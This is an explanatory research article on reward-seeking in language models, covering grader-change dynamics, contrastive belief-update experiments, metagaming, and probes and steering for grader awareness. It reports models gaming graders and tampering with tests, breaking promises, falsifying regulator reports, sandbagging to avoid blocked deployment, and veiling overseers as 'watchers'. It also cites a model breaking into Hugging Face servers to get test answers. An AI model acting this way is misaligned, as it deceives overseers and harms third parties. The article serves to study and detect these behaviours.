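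When labels changed often and the examples were reliable, the networks relied on the prompt. When labels were stable, they generally relied on their weights, but they kept using the prompt if the examples were perfectly reliable. In one condition with stable labels, the networks used the prompt early in training but gradually stopped. These results fit the idea that frequent changes favour adapting within an episode, as long as the episode contains reliable clues.

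However, these networks learned from correct answers, not rewards, and copying a label from a prompt isn't reward-seeking. The changing-grader calculation doesn't single out reward-seeking either, because any strategy that scores 0.7 from the first update gains just as much, including a habit of doing whatever the documentation describes as preferred. Frequent changes therefore favour models that use information about the current grader, whether or not they seek reward.

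If the prompt also shows that a grader is new, the comparison between two fixed strategies no longer applies, because the model can switch between them. Training could teach it to read the documentation while a grader is unfamiliar and to rely on local skill afterwards, much as the model in *Select and Improve* learned to match its reasoning to the problem. Reward-seeking would then persist however often the grader changes, but only on tasks where the grader is still unfamiliar.

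### The starting foothold

Training can't strengthen a strategy that the model never tries. The model also learns nothing from a group of attempts at a task if they all get the same score. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that they could predict whether a model would learn to switch tools by using the expected number of groups with at least one attempt that switched and won. With about 35 such groups, the model had an even chance of learning to switch. When switching was too rare to produce that many, training made it rarer.

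If the same figure held for reward-seeking, and one attempt in 10,000 both sought reward and succeeded, a run with groups of 16 would need about 22,000 groups for an even chance of reward-seeking getting started. This estimate is only a rough guide, because the figure varied with the training recipe and comes from networks thousands of times smaller than today's leading models. A change of grader could help reward-seeking get started, because a successful reward-seeking attempt stands out more when the usual approach has begun to fail.

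Language models may already have this foothold. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that several leading models reasoned about what their grader would reward partway through training, without special prompting. Such reasoning has also become more common in some training runs.

A small lead at the start can become a large one even between motives that earn the same reward. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026), from the research group Geodesic, shows this with a simplified version of policy gradient training, in which each update strengthens a successful motive in proportion to how often the model already acts on it. Suppose a model fails on 90% of its attempts, succeeds on 6% because it wants to help, and succeeds on 4% because it wants reward. By the time it fails on only 1%, it would succeed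 on about 91% because it wants to help and about 8% because it wants reward. Under replicator dynamics, the ratio between the two motives would have stayed at 6 to 4.

So if helpful motives and reward-seeking score equally well, the outcome may depend mostly on what the model was like before reinforcement learning. Changing graders would affect the outcome by making those two scores unequal. In the post's other example, honest attempts earn 0.8 on average and cheating always earns 1. A model that rarely cheats at the start first learns to solve the tasks honestly, but switches to cheating with enough further training.

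### An experiment

Researchers could test the changing-grader calculation by fine-tuning a model until about 5% of its attempts involve reasoning about the grader, then training several copies on the same coding tasks for 1,200 updates:

- one copy with 24 graders in succession, for 50 updates each
- one with 3 graders in succession, for 400 updates each
- one with all 24 graders mixed together throughout.

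Each grader would reward arbitrary features, such as long comments or short function names, and the project's documentation would describe what the current grader rewards. The mixed run is included because more frequent changes also mean more graders, and that variety alone might favour reward-seeking. Repeating all three runs without the descriptions would show how much the results depend on the model being able to tell what the grader rewards.

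After each change, the researchers would record the scores of reward-seeking attempts separately from those of other attempts. These scores would replace the invented 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 and give a threshold for that model. *Physics of RL* also recommends small, purpose-built experiments, on the grounds that too much happens at once in large existing training runs to test any single assumption.

As well as counting how often the model mentions its grader, the researchers would need to freeze each copy and change what it believes its grader rewards, as Højmark and colleagues do. If the copy trained with 24 graders in succession also follows descriptions of another team's grader, then frequent changes have taught it to follow documentation, and the calculation will have predicted its scores correctly without identifying its goal.

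## Do models change what they do when their beliefs about the grader change?

To separate reward-seeking from habit, researchers need a model to learn that its grader wants something new without rewarding the model for doing it, since the reward could create a new habit. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tried it on several models.

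It can be hard to tell from a model's answer whether it is seeking reward. In one example, a user asked for a random odd number, and a stray block of text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. A version of OpenAI's o3 model saved late in training reasoned about the grader and answered 4. This answer looks like reward-seeking, but a model may also suspect that a grader described in the prompt is part of a test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the full account of the experiments, quotes a model that decided to side with users because it thought graders would reward that. Its answer would look loyal to users even though it was trying to please a grader.

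### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The researchers therefore changed what the model believed before the test began. They used a language model to write thousands of documents, such as news articles, textbooks and internal memos, set in a world where graders prefer a certain style of code. They then trained the model under study to predict these documents, which changes its weights without rewarding any attempt at a task. The documents describe what graders and other people prefer but never how AI models respond, so the model has no examples of AI models obeying these preferences to copy.

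The preferences concerned three style choices that rarely affect whether code works: whether to build a list with a single expression (a list comprehension) or a loop, whether to put text in single or double quotation marks, and whether a program should catch an error and continue or stop.

If the documents state only that the grader rewards comprehensions, and the model starts to write more of them, it may be seeking reward. It may also assume that users want whatever the grader rewards, or the documents may just have brought comprehensions to mind. The second possibility caused a problem in early trials. The researchers had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional EU regulation that required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with EU law, and wrote comprehensions.

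The solution was to set the grader against someone else. One copy of the model learns that the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops, while a second copy learns the reverse. The measure is then

grader gap = C(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − C(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions)

where C is the percentage of answers that use comprehensions. A model that always sides with the grader has a gap of 100 points, and one that always sides with users has a gap of −100. A model that ignores both has a gap of 0, but so does one that sides with each half the time. The gap therefore shows which party has more influence, and leaves open how much influence they have between them. Each copy reads about 4,600 documents in favour of each style, so merely reading about comprehensions should affect both copies alike.

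The researchers made most comparisons in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)) for a rate p, because a rate already near 0% or 100% can't get much closer to that limit. A rise from 50% to 59% adds 0.36 to the log-odds, while a rise from 90% to 99% adds 2.40.

### Code style and broken promises

The researchers applied the method to four versions of o3, saved at different points during reinforcement learning aimed at improving its capabilities. They tested every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the earliest version and the latest, whichever party the grader was paired with. The gaps between the other three parties changed comparatively little.

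The grader's lead over users clearly grew on short Python problems, but it probably shrank on a test that combined coding with an ethical dilemma.

A second experiment tested honesty instead of code style. The model needed an editing tool to finish a coding task, and a supervisor would grant access to the tool only if the model promised never to use it. One copy of the model had learned from its documents that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

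| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

Before the researchers changed its beliefs, the late version already broke promises about as often as it did after learning that the grader rewards completion. The documents therefore did not teach it to break them. The copy that learned that the grader rewards honesty kept its word 91% of the time, even though its documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. The difference between the copies shows how much those honest answers depended on what the model believed about the grader, so the answers alone would not show that it valued honesty.

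In the early version, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises well below where it started. The researchers suspect that so much text about honesty made the model more honest in general. This affected both copies, so it doesn't explain the gap between them, but it makes the 40% and 24% figures poor estimates of how the original model behaves.

The late version also had the larger gap in a second honesty test, where the model could avoid a penalty only by falsifying reports to a regulator.

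### Models whose loyalties were known

The researchers checked the method on models whose preferences they had set themselves. They trained one copy of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, on examples of siding with the grader, a second on examples of siding with users, and a third on examples of siding with OpenAI's leadership. On the short Python problems, each model favoured the party it had been trained to please. For instance, the model trained to please graders favoured the grader over users by 81 points on comprehensions.

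The results were weaker for the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three other coding tests. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* attributes this to the original gpt-oss-120b's preference for the grader, which training reduced on all four tests but did not fully overcome. The explanation is plausible, but anyone who saw only the final gaps on those three tests would have misjudged how the model was trained. A change between two versions of a model is therefore better evidence than the size or sign of a single gap.

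These three models learned by imitating examples, which may produce shallower preferences than reinforcement learning does. For a more realistic test, Redwood Research supplied two models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks through reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues found that this training raised the mean gap in favour of the grader on comprehensions from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Redwood had already judged that the gpt-oss model sought reward more strongly. The documents never mention cheating, so a narrow habit of tampering with tests would not explain why these models also adopted the grader's preference on comprehensions.

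The documents may change more than beliefs, though. Redwood's gpt-oss model had learned to edit its test files. After document training, it did so in only 2% of attempts at a task with an impossible test, no more often than the ordinary model. It still cheated by writing code that gave the required wrong answer for that test's input. It got the impossible test to pass 39% of the time, compared with 16% for the ordinary model.

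Each reported rate also comes from a single trained copy. When the researchers trained one set-up five times with an earlier recipe, the results varied by at most 6 points, but the five runs shared most of their documents. That much variation could matter for the early version's 16-point gap on promises, but it would matter little for the late version's 78-point gap.

### Which preferences come to mind?

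A model can recall a fact when asked and still not consider it during a task. When asked directly, all four versions of o3 reliably recalled the grader's preferences and usually recalled the other party's. But on the four original coding tests, their written reasoning hardly ever mentioned anyone's preferences except the grader's. The late version generally mentioned the grader's preferences more often than the early one. On ten further tests, among the attempts with the longest reasoning, the share that mentioned a preference from the documents rose from about 1% in the earliest version to 11% in the latest.

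This weakens the contrast between the two parties. If the model recalls only the grader's preference, it may assume that users share it, which the opposing documents should have prevented. The gaps between users, leadership and EU law can't rule this out. They started small and could stay small even if later versions relied much more on the documents, whereas an existing preference for the grader would grow in that case.

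The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only attempts whose reasoning recalled at least one preference correctly and none incorrectly. The average gap in the grader's favour still grew, but on each of the ten further tests this filter kept at most 1.1% of the earliest version's attempts. It also kept attempts that recalled only the grader's preference, so some of the growth may come from the model thinking about the grader more often without giving the grader's preferences more weight.

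But what a model recalls may depend on whom it is trying to please. After learning what both OpenAI's leadership and EU law preferred, the model trained to please the leadership could state the law's preference only 27% of the time. Without the documents about the leadership, its recall rose to 100%. In some of its wrong answers, it recalled both preferences, reasoned about what the leadership would like to hear, and gave the leadership's preference as the law's. Likewise, if a model thinks of its grader and forgets its users, that may be part of what makes it a reward-seeker.

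Disbelief seems a less likely explanation. A search of about 80,000 attempts by all the models found only one in which a model openly wondered whether the information about graders was a red herring. However, a model could have doubts without writing them down.

The o3 results come from one training run and versions that had not yet had safety training, so they don't show how the released o3 would behave. But the 33-point gap in the ordinary gpt-oss-120b shows that a released model can favour the grader in this test.

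### Does the model expect a reward?

These experiments are strong evidence that models use their beliefs about the grader when choosing what to do. The two copies have learned different things about the grader, and they write different code and differ in whether they keep a promise, though neither has been rewarded for the new behaviour. A lookup table or a fixed habit of writing loops would produce a gap of 0 between the copies.

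These results are weaker evidence that a model has a goal, because it might just follow the rule "do whatever graders are said to reward". Documents stating that the grader never sees certain tasks could help distinguish this rule from a goal of earning reward. On those tasks, a model that writes comprehensions to earn reward would no longer have a reason to write them, while a model following the rule would keep writing them.

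The gap also doesn't show whether a model wants reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding retraining. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking, and both would produce the same gap. Researchers might separate the two with documents stating that graders still assign scores but that nobody uses them to train or select models. A model that valued reward for its own sake would still want a high score, but one that sought reward to avoid retraining would no longer have that reason to want one.

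### What models write about their graders

Reading a model's reasoning takes far fewer resources than training dozens of copies. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, March 2026), Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya examined o3's reasoning at different stages of the same kind of training. They use "metagaming" for reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario. For example, a model asked to fix code might speculate about hidden tests that will run after it submits its answer.

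The share of alignment-test attempts in which the model said it was taking an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage of training included no alignment tasks. On capability tests the share stayed at zero, but metagaming in the broader sense rose on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning doesn't explain all of the increase, because in the test about falsifying reports, metagaming became steadily more common while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

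The increase also depended on whether the model had a reason to underperform. In one quiz, the prompt warned that a score above a certain threshold would block the model's deployment, and reasoning about being evaluated became much more common during training. It did not when the prompt warned that a score below the threshold would block deployment.

Between the end of this training and the release of o3, which included safety training, the rates moved in different directions:

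| Test | Metagaming before safety training | Metagaming in released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Quiz where a high score blocks deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% |
| Falsifying reports | 54.9% | 2.7% |

Deliberate underperformance on the quiz also rose, from 1.7% to 10.8%, while falsification on the reports fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The fall in falsification looks like a success for safety training, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether metagaming fell because the model stopped relying on guesses about its grader or because it stopped writing them down.

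Other evidence also suggests that written reasoning misses a good deal of the behavior aimed at the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* reports that, on tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 reasoned explicitly about the grader in 30% to 32% of attempts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. Each version therefore took such actions without explicit reasoning about the grader in at least 7% of attempts.

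A model can also reason about its grader without acting on that reasoning. In a survey test where the model could misreport its own earlier answers to a safety board, reasoning about oversight and reward became more common during training, but the rate of misbehaviour ended close to where it began. Passages about the grader are also hard to find, because o3 came to use words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whoever or whatever might be judging it. OpenAI found these terms only after extensive reading by hand.

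### Reflexes or the pursuit of reward?

In August 2026, a critic of the metagaming research started an argument about how much of models' everyday behaviour such findings explain. The critic distinguished "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit". A reflex is a behaviour that training rewarded and the model continues whatever it learns during a conversation. A model that flexibly pursues reward changes its behaviour when evidence suggests that something else would earn more. Psychologists make a similar distinction between habits and goal-directed behaviour, which they test by making an outcome less valuable and checking whether the behaviour changes. For models, the test is whether behaviour changes in response to evidence in the conversation.

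The critic's main example of a reflex was the mannered prose of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. After a user says its stock phrases are irritating, the model can explain exactly why they don't work on that user, then use them again. A model trying to please the user, or to please a judge who cares about the user's reaction, should stop using them.

The critic accepted that models sometimes pursue reward flexibly. In one recent incident, an OpenAI model used stolen passwords and unknown software flaws to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to a cybersecurity test. But in the critic's daily work, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hardly ever cheated. A model that sought reward everywhere would waste much of its time looking for answer keys that don't exist. The critic suggested that models pursue reward when a task looks like a graded exercise, and otherwise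 behave much like ordinary assistants with some odd habits left over from training.

A researcher on both the metagaming and the contrastive work replied that this gave too much weight to one person's experience, since other heavy users report fairly regular cheating in ordinary coding, and that nobody had claimed models cheat all the time. The researcher also questioned the critic's view that skill at software design, which is hard to score automatically, must have carried over from tasks that are easier to check. Developers probably train for good design too, using other models as graders. If so, graders may be rewarding some of the helpful behaviour seen in everyday work.

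They also argued about the word "metagaming". The critic objected that a model can't determine what a prompt's author considers outside the scenario. In one test question, the model must say whether a piece of text is part of a process developers use to oversee it, which is hard to do without thinking about who wrote the question and why. The researcher agreed that the concept was loose but pointed to clearer cases, such as a model that worries about a monitor the task never mentions.

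The two sides disagreed less than their tone suggested. The critic already accepted that models adapt to what they believe graders want, and cited the contrastive experiments. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* treats reward-seeking as something a model may do on some kinds of task and not others. The two sides still disagree about how common reward-seeking is in ordinary use, and whether reflexes are really different from it. Another participant suggested that more varied training could make reflexes respond to more and more features of a situation, until the difference became hard to see.

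The contrastive results show that the tested models weren't just following fixed habits, at least for code style and promises. They are much weaker evidence about everyday use, because most of the tests were short, artificial coding problems. Differences in supervision might also be a simpler explanation for users' conflicting reports. People who check a model's work every few minutes tend to see little cheating, while some who leave agents running for hours see a lot.

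The same pairs of copies could help test the critic's suggestion. Researchers could present the same coding job as a scored exercise and as a message from a colleague, each in short and long versions. If models pursue reward mainly when they think they are being graded, the grader gap should be large for the exercise and close to zero for the message at both lengths.

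## What has been found inside models about reward and graders?

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* infers what a model represents from how its behaviour changes with its beliefs. Researchers have also examined models' activations while they work, and found some signals that predict whether an answer will be right and others that appear when the model is likely to be graded.

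### Reading an activation and changing it

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds up the results, and classifies the activation by the total. Suppose one layer of the coding model computes two numbers, usually (3, 1) when the reviewer grades the task and (1, 1) when the hidden tests do. A probe that gives the first number a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0 can tell the tasks apart by checking whether the total is above 2. Real layers compute thousands of numbers, and a training procedure finds the weights from labelled examples.

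Steering changes the activation while the model runs. The difference between the two typical activations, (2, 0), is a direction. If researchers subtract it during a task graded by the reviewer, (3, 1) becomes (1, 1), so the rest of the network receives the activation typical of a task graded by the hidden tests. If the model then writes longer patches, that difference was part of the reason it wrote short ones.

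A successful probe is evidence that a model contains some information, and successful steering is evidence that the model uses it. Both methods need controls. A probe may pick up something that merely occurs alongside the property of interest, such as the team's name at the top of the task. If the probe is itself a neural network, it may also combine clues that the model never combines. Steering can disrupt a model regardless of what the direction represents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report published with Claude Opus 4.8, reports that the model misbehaved more in simulated scenarios when researchers subtracted directions linked to awareness of being tested. But directions from unrelated pairs of sentences, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it, also increased misbehaviour, though by less.

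### Neurons that predict success

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for a signal of how well an answer is going. They gave models questions with checkable answers and set the reward to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Their probe is a small two-layer network, not a linear one. After each token it takes the activation from one layer and predicts the final reward. Its error is

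error = γ × (prediction after this token) − (prediction before it)

and at the end of the answer the actual reward takes the place of the later prediction. With γ at 1, a prediction that rises from 0.5 to 0.7 counts as an error of 0.2. Training reduces the sum of the squared errors, so each prediction learns from the next one, much as entries in the Q-learning table do.

Xu and colleagues then ranked the numbers in the activation by how heavily the probe weighted them and discarded the lowest. The probe predicted about as well with less than 1% of the numbers as with all of them. They call each remaining number a value neuron. They found value neurons in Qwen, Llama and Phi models, on tasks that included mathematics, science questions and coding.

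Predictions made before the model started writing were only moderately accurate. By the end of the response, in most tests, the probe scored a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one more than 80% of the time.

A second set of neurons, which the paper calls dopamine neurons, tracks changes in the chance of success. To measure those changes, the researchers stopped the model after each paragraph and had it finish the answer several times. In their examples, one neuron's activity peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a logical mistake.

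To find out whether value neurons matter to the model, Xu and colleagues set the top 1% to zero in one layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which normally solved 75.2% of a set of mathematics problems. They compared the damage with that from zeroing other sets of neurons of the same size:

| Neurons set to zero | Accuracy, average over four layers | Accuracy, layer 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Value neurons | 20.3% | 13.6% |
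| Random neurons | 74.6% | 73.4% |
| Neurons that best predict the next token | 76.4% | 76.8% |
| Neurons with the largest weights | 71.6% | 61.6% |
| Neurons chosen by Wanda, a pruning method | 65.8% | 48.2% |

The model depends on these neurons, but perhaps not for their predictions. A few of a language model's activations are often far larger than the rest, and setting them to zero can wreck its output. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the value neurons may overlap with these large activations. Wanda, the control that takes activation size into account, did more damage than the others, so size may explain part of the effect.

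Zeroing value neurons in layer 2 cut accuracy by 38 and 40 points on two sets of mathematics problems and by 16 points on science questions, but changed it by less than 4 points on two tests of factual recall. Xu and colleagues suggest that the neurons may therefore be specific to reward. A simpler explanation is that reasoning takes more steps than recall. If the intervention spoiled 3% of steps, a one-step answer would remain intact 97% of the time, but a 20-step answer only 54% of the time.

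The locations of value neurons are fairly stable. Xu and colleagues trained separate probes on three datasets and found that the most important neurons overlapped more than chance would explain. Two random subsets, each with 1% of the neurons, would have about 0.5% of their combined members in common. The overlap also exceeded chance between two models trained from the same base model in different reinforcement learning runs. Because each probe was fitted anew, these results show that the information sits in similar places, but not that a probe fitted in one setting predicts correctly in another.

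### From success to the grader

The reward in these experiments is whether the answer is correct. A model could produce the signal by registering that a problem is hard or that a step looks wrong, without representing a grader. Suppose the coding model has written a long patch that works. An estimate of reward should be higher for a reviewer who likes long patches than for one who likes short ones, while an estimate of whether the patch works should be the same for both. Xu and colleagues never vary the grader while keeping the answer the same, so their results can't show whether the signal is an estimate of reward or of correctness.

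A model might also represent the reviewer's taste without acting on it. So evidence that a model predicts success doesn't show that it represents a grader, and evidence that it represents a grader doesn't show that it chooses actions to get reward.

Xu and colleagues offer a reason to expect value information in a capable model. In an idealised policy that prefers better actions but still makes some random choices,

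log π(a | s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / τ

where Q is the action's value, as in Q-learning, V is the value of the state and τ sets how random the choices are. The policy seems to contain value information, but it depends only on the difference between Q and V. A model facing continuations worth 0.9 and 0.8 would choose just as it would if they were worth 0.3 and 0.2, so it needs no record of whether its overall chances are good or poor. Xu and colleagues present the formula as motivation and not as a proof, and the case for value neurons rests on the experiments.

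### Unspoken signs of a grader

Anthropic has looked for representations of graders more directly. Its main tool is a natural language autoencoder, which includes a network that turns an activation into a short text description. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic sampled tens of thousands of reinforcement learning episodes, decoded the activations at 50 random tokens in each, and had a Claude model judge whether the descriptions concerned a grader or its criteria. In about 5% of episodes they did, even though neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading. In 0.5% of all episodes, including some whose prompts mentioned grading, a second classifier flagged the model as adapting its behaviour to game the grader.

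The 5% figure could be too low or too high. If the signal is present at 1% of an episode's tokens, a sample of 50 tokens will miss it about 60% of the time. But if a single token is enough to flag an episode, a false alarm rate of one token in 1,000 would by itself flag about 5% of episodes. Anthropic has some evidence from other experiments that the signals aren't just artifacts of the decoder, but it does not trust the method to give precise rates.

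Early in training, Opus 4.8 also wrote about graders openly. While adding a post to a scheduling tool, it listed what a grader would probably check, although nobody had mentioned a grader. In another task, the user wanted a lesson to go live on a date that had already passed. The model speculated that the grader's clock might be running behind, and didn't ask the user about the date. Anthropic found no clear cases like these in the final model.

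Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same weights, reports a more detailed study. The researchers used a version of the model other than the released one. They divided coding environments into high-risk ones, where a model could more easily exploit an AI grader, and lower-risk ones. The decoder found signs of a grader more often in the high-risk environments, and signs of exploiting one almost only there. Most of the descriptions mentioned only that a grader existed.

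Since the decoder can invent things, the researchers checked it with directions like the one in the two-number example. They took the model's activations at the end of the phrase "The Assistant is writing code:" and at the end of a longer version, which added that the code was part of a training episode and would be graded. They subtracted the first activation from the second, then measured how closely activations from real episodes pointed in the resulting direction. Activations from the high-risk environments pointed that way more strongly, as did activations from the episodes the decoder had flagged within those environments.

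The second comparison is more useful because the two sets of environments also differ in their prompts and objectives. Its agreement with the decoder makes it unlikely that the decoder's output is purely invented. But both methods use the same activations, so both could be detecting something that often accompanies grading, such as unusually detailed instructions.

Anthropic also tried to measure grader awareness with a third method, sparse autoencoders, and could not. Sparse autoencoders break an activation down into a large set of possible features, only a few of which are active at a time. The autoencoders Anthropic used may have lacked the relevant features, or its procedure for interpreting features may have missed them. Since "the model expects a grader to judge its style" combines several ideas, there may be no single feature for it. The null result is therefore weak evidence against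 the other findings, but it means they lack support from one of the field's standard tools.

In the high-risk environments, the decoder found more signs of graders as training went on. A monitor that reads the model's written reasoning also flagged more episodes over time, but far fewer than the decoder did.

### What happens without the signal

To test whether the model used this information, Anthropic subtracted grader-related directions during high-risk coding tasks, with the train sentences as a control. They subtracted weakly enough that output quality barely fell. The model then became less likely to tell users that minor decisions were judgement calls, advertise its own good conduct, or declare that it had followed instructions. It also earned less reward for its behaviour. The content of its solutions changed much less than their presentation, and the researchers saw no marked increase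 in misaligned behaviour.

This is evidence for a use claim about the three habits, but the wording of the prompts allows another explanation. Two of the three directions came from prompts about exploiting an AI judge, and one of those prompts mentioned a style that exploits it. Subtracting that direction might suppress a showy style directly, even if the model still expected to be graded just as much. The most specific direction reduced reward the most, which fits this explanation as well as Anthropic's. The remaining prompt mentioned only that the Assistant was writing code in a training environment and would be graded, so its direction is a cleaner test.

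Another experiment suggests that awareness of graders is only part of the cause of these habits. When the researchers rewrote training prompts to look more like real use, the habits became less common and reward fell, but the decoder found only modestly fewer signs of a grader. It rarely found those signs in actual use inside the company.

These findings don't show that the model has reward as a goal, because it could have learned a habit of flagging judgement calls whenever a task looks like a graded exercise. Anthropic suggests also testing whether steering the model towards grader awareness makes it exploit its tasks more. If the model looked for new ways to score well in unfamiliar tasks, a fixed set of habits would be a poor explanation.

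A model can also represent a grader while behaving well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a simulated conversation in which a user became heavily dependent on an early version of the model. The model declined to make major decisions for the user and kept suggesting friends and a therapist. The decoder described the exchange as "a reward-model scoring example", although nobody had mentioned grading. The conversation was in fact a test, so this description may have been accurate. It doesn't show whether the model would have given worse advice to a real user.

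### Decoding a goal that the prompt supplies

Researchers have also looked for goals that have nothing to do with a grader. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* studied OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B as it moved through grids towards a goal square. The grids came in five sizes, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and six wall densities. There were ten grids for each combination and the model attempted each grid ten times, for a total of 3,000 attempts. The prompt showed the whole grid as text, so the model didn't have to explore or remember anything.

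The model's performance did not change significantly when the researchers reflected or rotated a grid, or swapped the start and the goal. This is evidence against the model relying on a habit such as always heading right, which explained why the other agent ran past the coin.

The researchers then trained probes on the model's activations before and after it reasoned about its next move. The probes recovered a rough map with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, along with plans several moves long. The activations held more information about the layout and longer plans before reasoning, and more about the next move afterwards. The model's moves were broadly consistent with the decoded maps. Such maps could help researchers tell whether a model is mistaken about where the goal is or is heading somewhere else.

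But it would not explain why the model moved towards a useless key. In grids with no door to open, the model picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards it.

The decoded goal is also one that the researchers put in the prompt, and even a model that only described grids would need to encode the goal's position. The results would support a stronger claim if researchers changed the encoded position and the model then moved toward the new square. The paper cites a precedent for such a causal test, a 2023 study by Li and colleagues of a model trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. That model's internal record of the board affected its predictions.

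### A probe for the next grader

None of these experiments replaced the grader. The theorems about memory imply that some tasks require information about the current reward, but they don't imply that a network still stores it in the same form after the grader changes. Researchers could test whether it does by fitting a probe under one grader and applying it, without refitting, under the next.

Suppose the coding model trains under a reviewer that prefers short patches, and then under one that prefers long ones. The researchers save a copy of the model at the end of each stage. They have the first copy read pairs of patches that differ in correctness, clarity or comments but not in length, and fit a probe to predict which patch the first reviewer scores higher. The patches in each pair must be the same length because otherwise the probe could simply learn to detect short patches.

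They then test the probe on 200 new pairs, each with a short patch and a long one that fix the same bug equally well. Say the probe ranks the short patch higher in 90% of pairs. It has then found something more general than the features it trained on. If it manages only 50%, the test ends there, because the probe hasn't found a signal that covers the reviewer's taste in length. Otherwise, the researchers apply the same probe to the second copy as it reads the same 200 pairs:

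| Pairs where the short patch still ranks higher | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| About 10% | The signal has changed with the reviewer |
| About 90% | The signal reflects a fixed quality, such as simplicity, or an out-of-date record of the first reviewer |
| About 50% | The signal has gone, or further training has moved it |

A result near 50% needs two more checks. The first is to train a third copy for just as long after the first stage, but with the original reviewer. If the old probe fails on that copy too, ordinary changes in the weights have made it obsolete, not the new reviewer. If it still works, the researchers can fit a new probe to the second copy, again without using length. If the new probe ranks the long patches higher, the model carries the information but encodes it differently for each reviewer. If it doesn't, the model may just have learned a habit of writing long patches.

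A result near 10% would be the most interesting, but by then the second copy writes long patches itself, so the signal might only reflect how closely a patch resembles the copy's own work. To rule that out, the researchers could return to the first copy and change only its beliefs about the reviewer, using documents that describe the new preference. If the signal switched to long patches while the copy was still no more likely to write them, it would be tracking the reviewer's preference rather than the copy's own style.

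Even then, the model might not act on the signal. To test this, the researchers could have it draft two patches and submit one, and use steering to swap the signal's values for the two drafts. If the swap didn't change which draft the model submitted, the signal would be a prediction that doesn't affect the choice. If it did, they could repeat the swap after convincing the model that nobody will score the patch. A model that chose drafts to get reward would then have no reason to switch, but one that uses the signal as a general measure of quality probably still would.

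## Is "the reward" a single goal when the reward changes?

Even if experiments showed that a coding model chooses its drafts to get reward, developers might not be able to predict what it would do if they replaced its grader. "Reward" can mean several things, and changing the grader can make those meanings conflict.

Suppose three automated reviewers, A, B and C, grade the model in turn. All three reward patches that work. A also gives a bonus for short patches, B for long ones and C for plenty of comments. A model that "wants the reward" might want:

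- patches that meet A's criteria, which it came to value while A was grading
- approval from whichever reviewer is grading
- a high recorded score for the current episode
- a high average score across the reviewers
- whatever the developers were trying to achieve with all three
- training to reinforce it and developers to keep it.

Some of these divide further. The recorded score could be the number in the developers' log or the number that the update rule uses. Redwood Research describes a model whose goal is the second. It would use any bug that let it overwrite that number, even if the tests failed and the log showed a low score.

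A model might also care about the discounted return from its current action instead of the total reward for the episode. When the only reward comes at the end, as is usual for language models, the same actions serve both goals. When an episode has several rewards, the goals can conflict. For example, a reward of 1.05 ten steps from now adds more to the total than a reward of 1 now, but with a discount factor of 0.99 it adds only 0.95 to the return.

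### A particular thing, or whatever fits the description

Philosophers distinguish wanting a particular thing from wanting whatever fits a description. Suppose an employee wants to impress the manager, Priya. If the employee wants to impress Priya in particular, her opinion will still matter to them after Tom replaces her. This is a *de re* want, from the Latin for "about the thing". If the employee wants to impress whoever is manager, they will care about Tom's opinion instead. This is a *de dicto* want, or "about what is said". Both wants can produce the same behaviour as long as Priya is the manager.

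A desire for short patches is *de re*, because it concerns a feature that A happened to reward, while a desire for approval from whoever is grading is *de dicto*. A model's goal could also be to satisfy A in particular, in which case it would start writing long patches if A came to prefer them. Even "the current grader" is ambiguous, because for a model working under B it could refer to B or to whoever is grading at each later moment.

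A desire for the recorded score is *de dicto*, because each episode has its own score and any grader can assign it. A desire for a high average is *de re* if the average covers A, B and C, and *de dicto* if it covers every grader the model will ever have. A model that wants whatever the developers meant has a *de dicto* goal, so it would change its behaviour on learning that it had misunderstood them. A model that has settled on working code as their meaning has a *de re* goal and would not change. A desire for reinforcement is *de dicto* about behaviour, since the model accepts any behaviour that training strengthens, but *de re* about the model, since it wants training to preserve this particular model.

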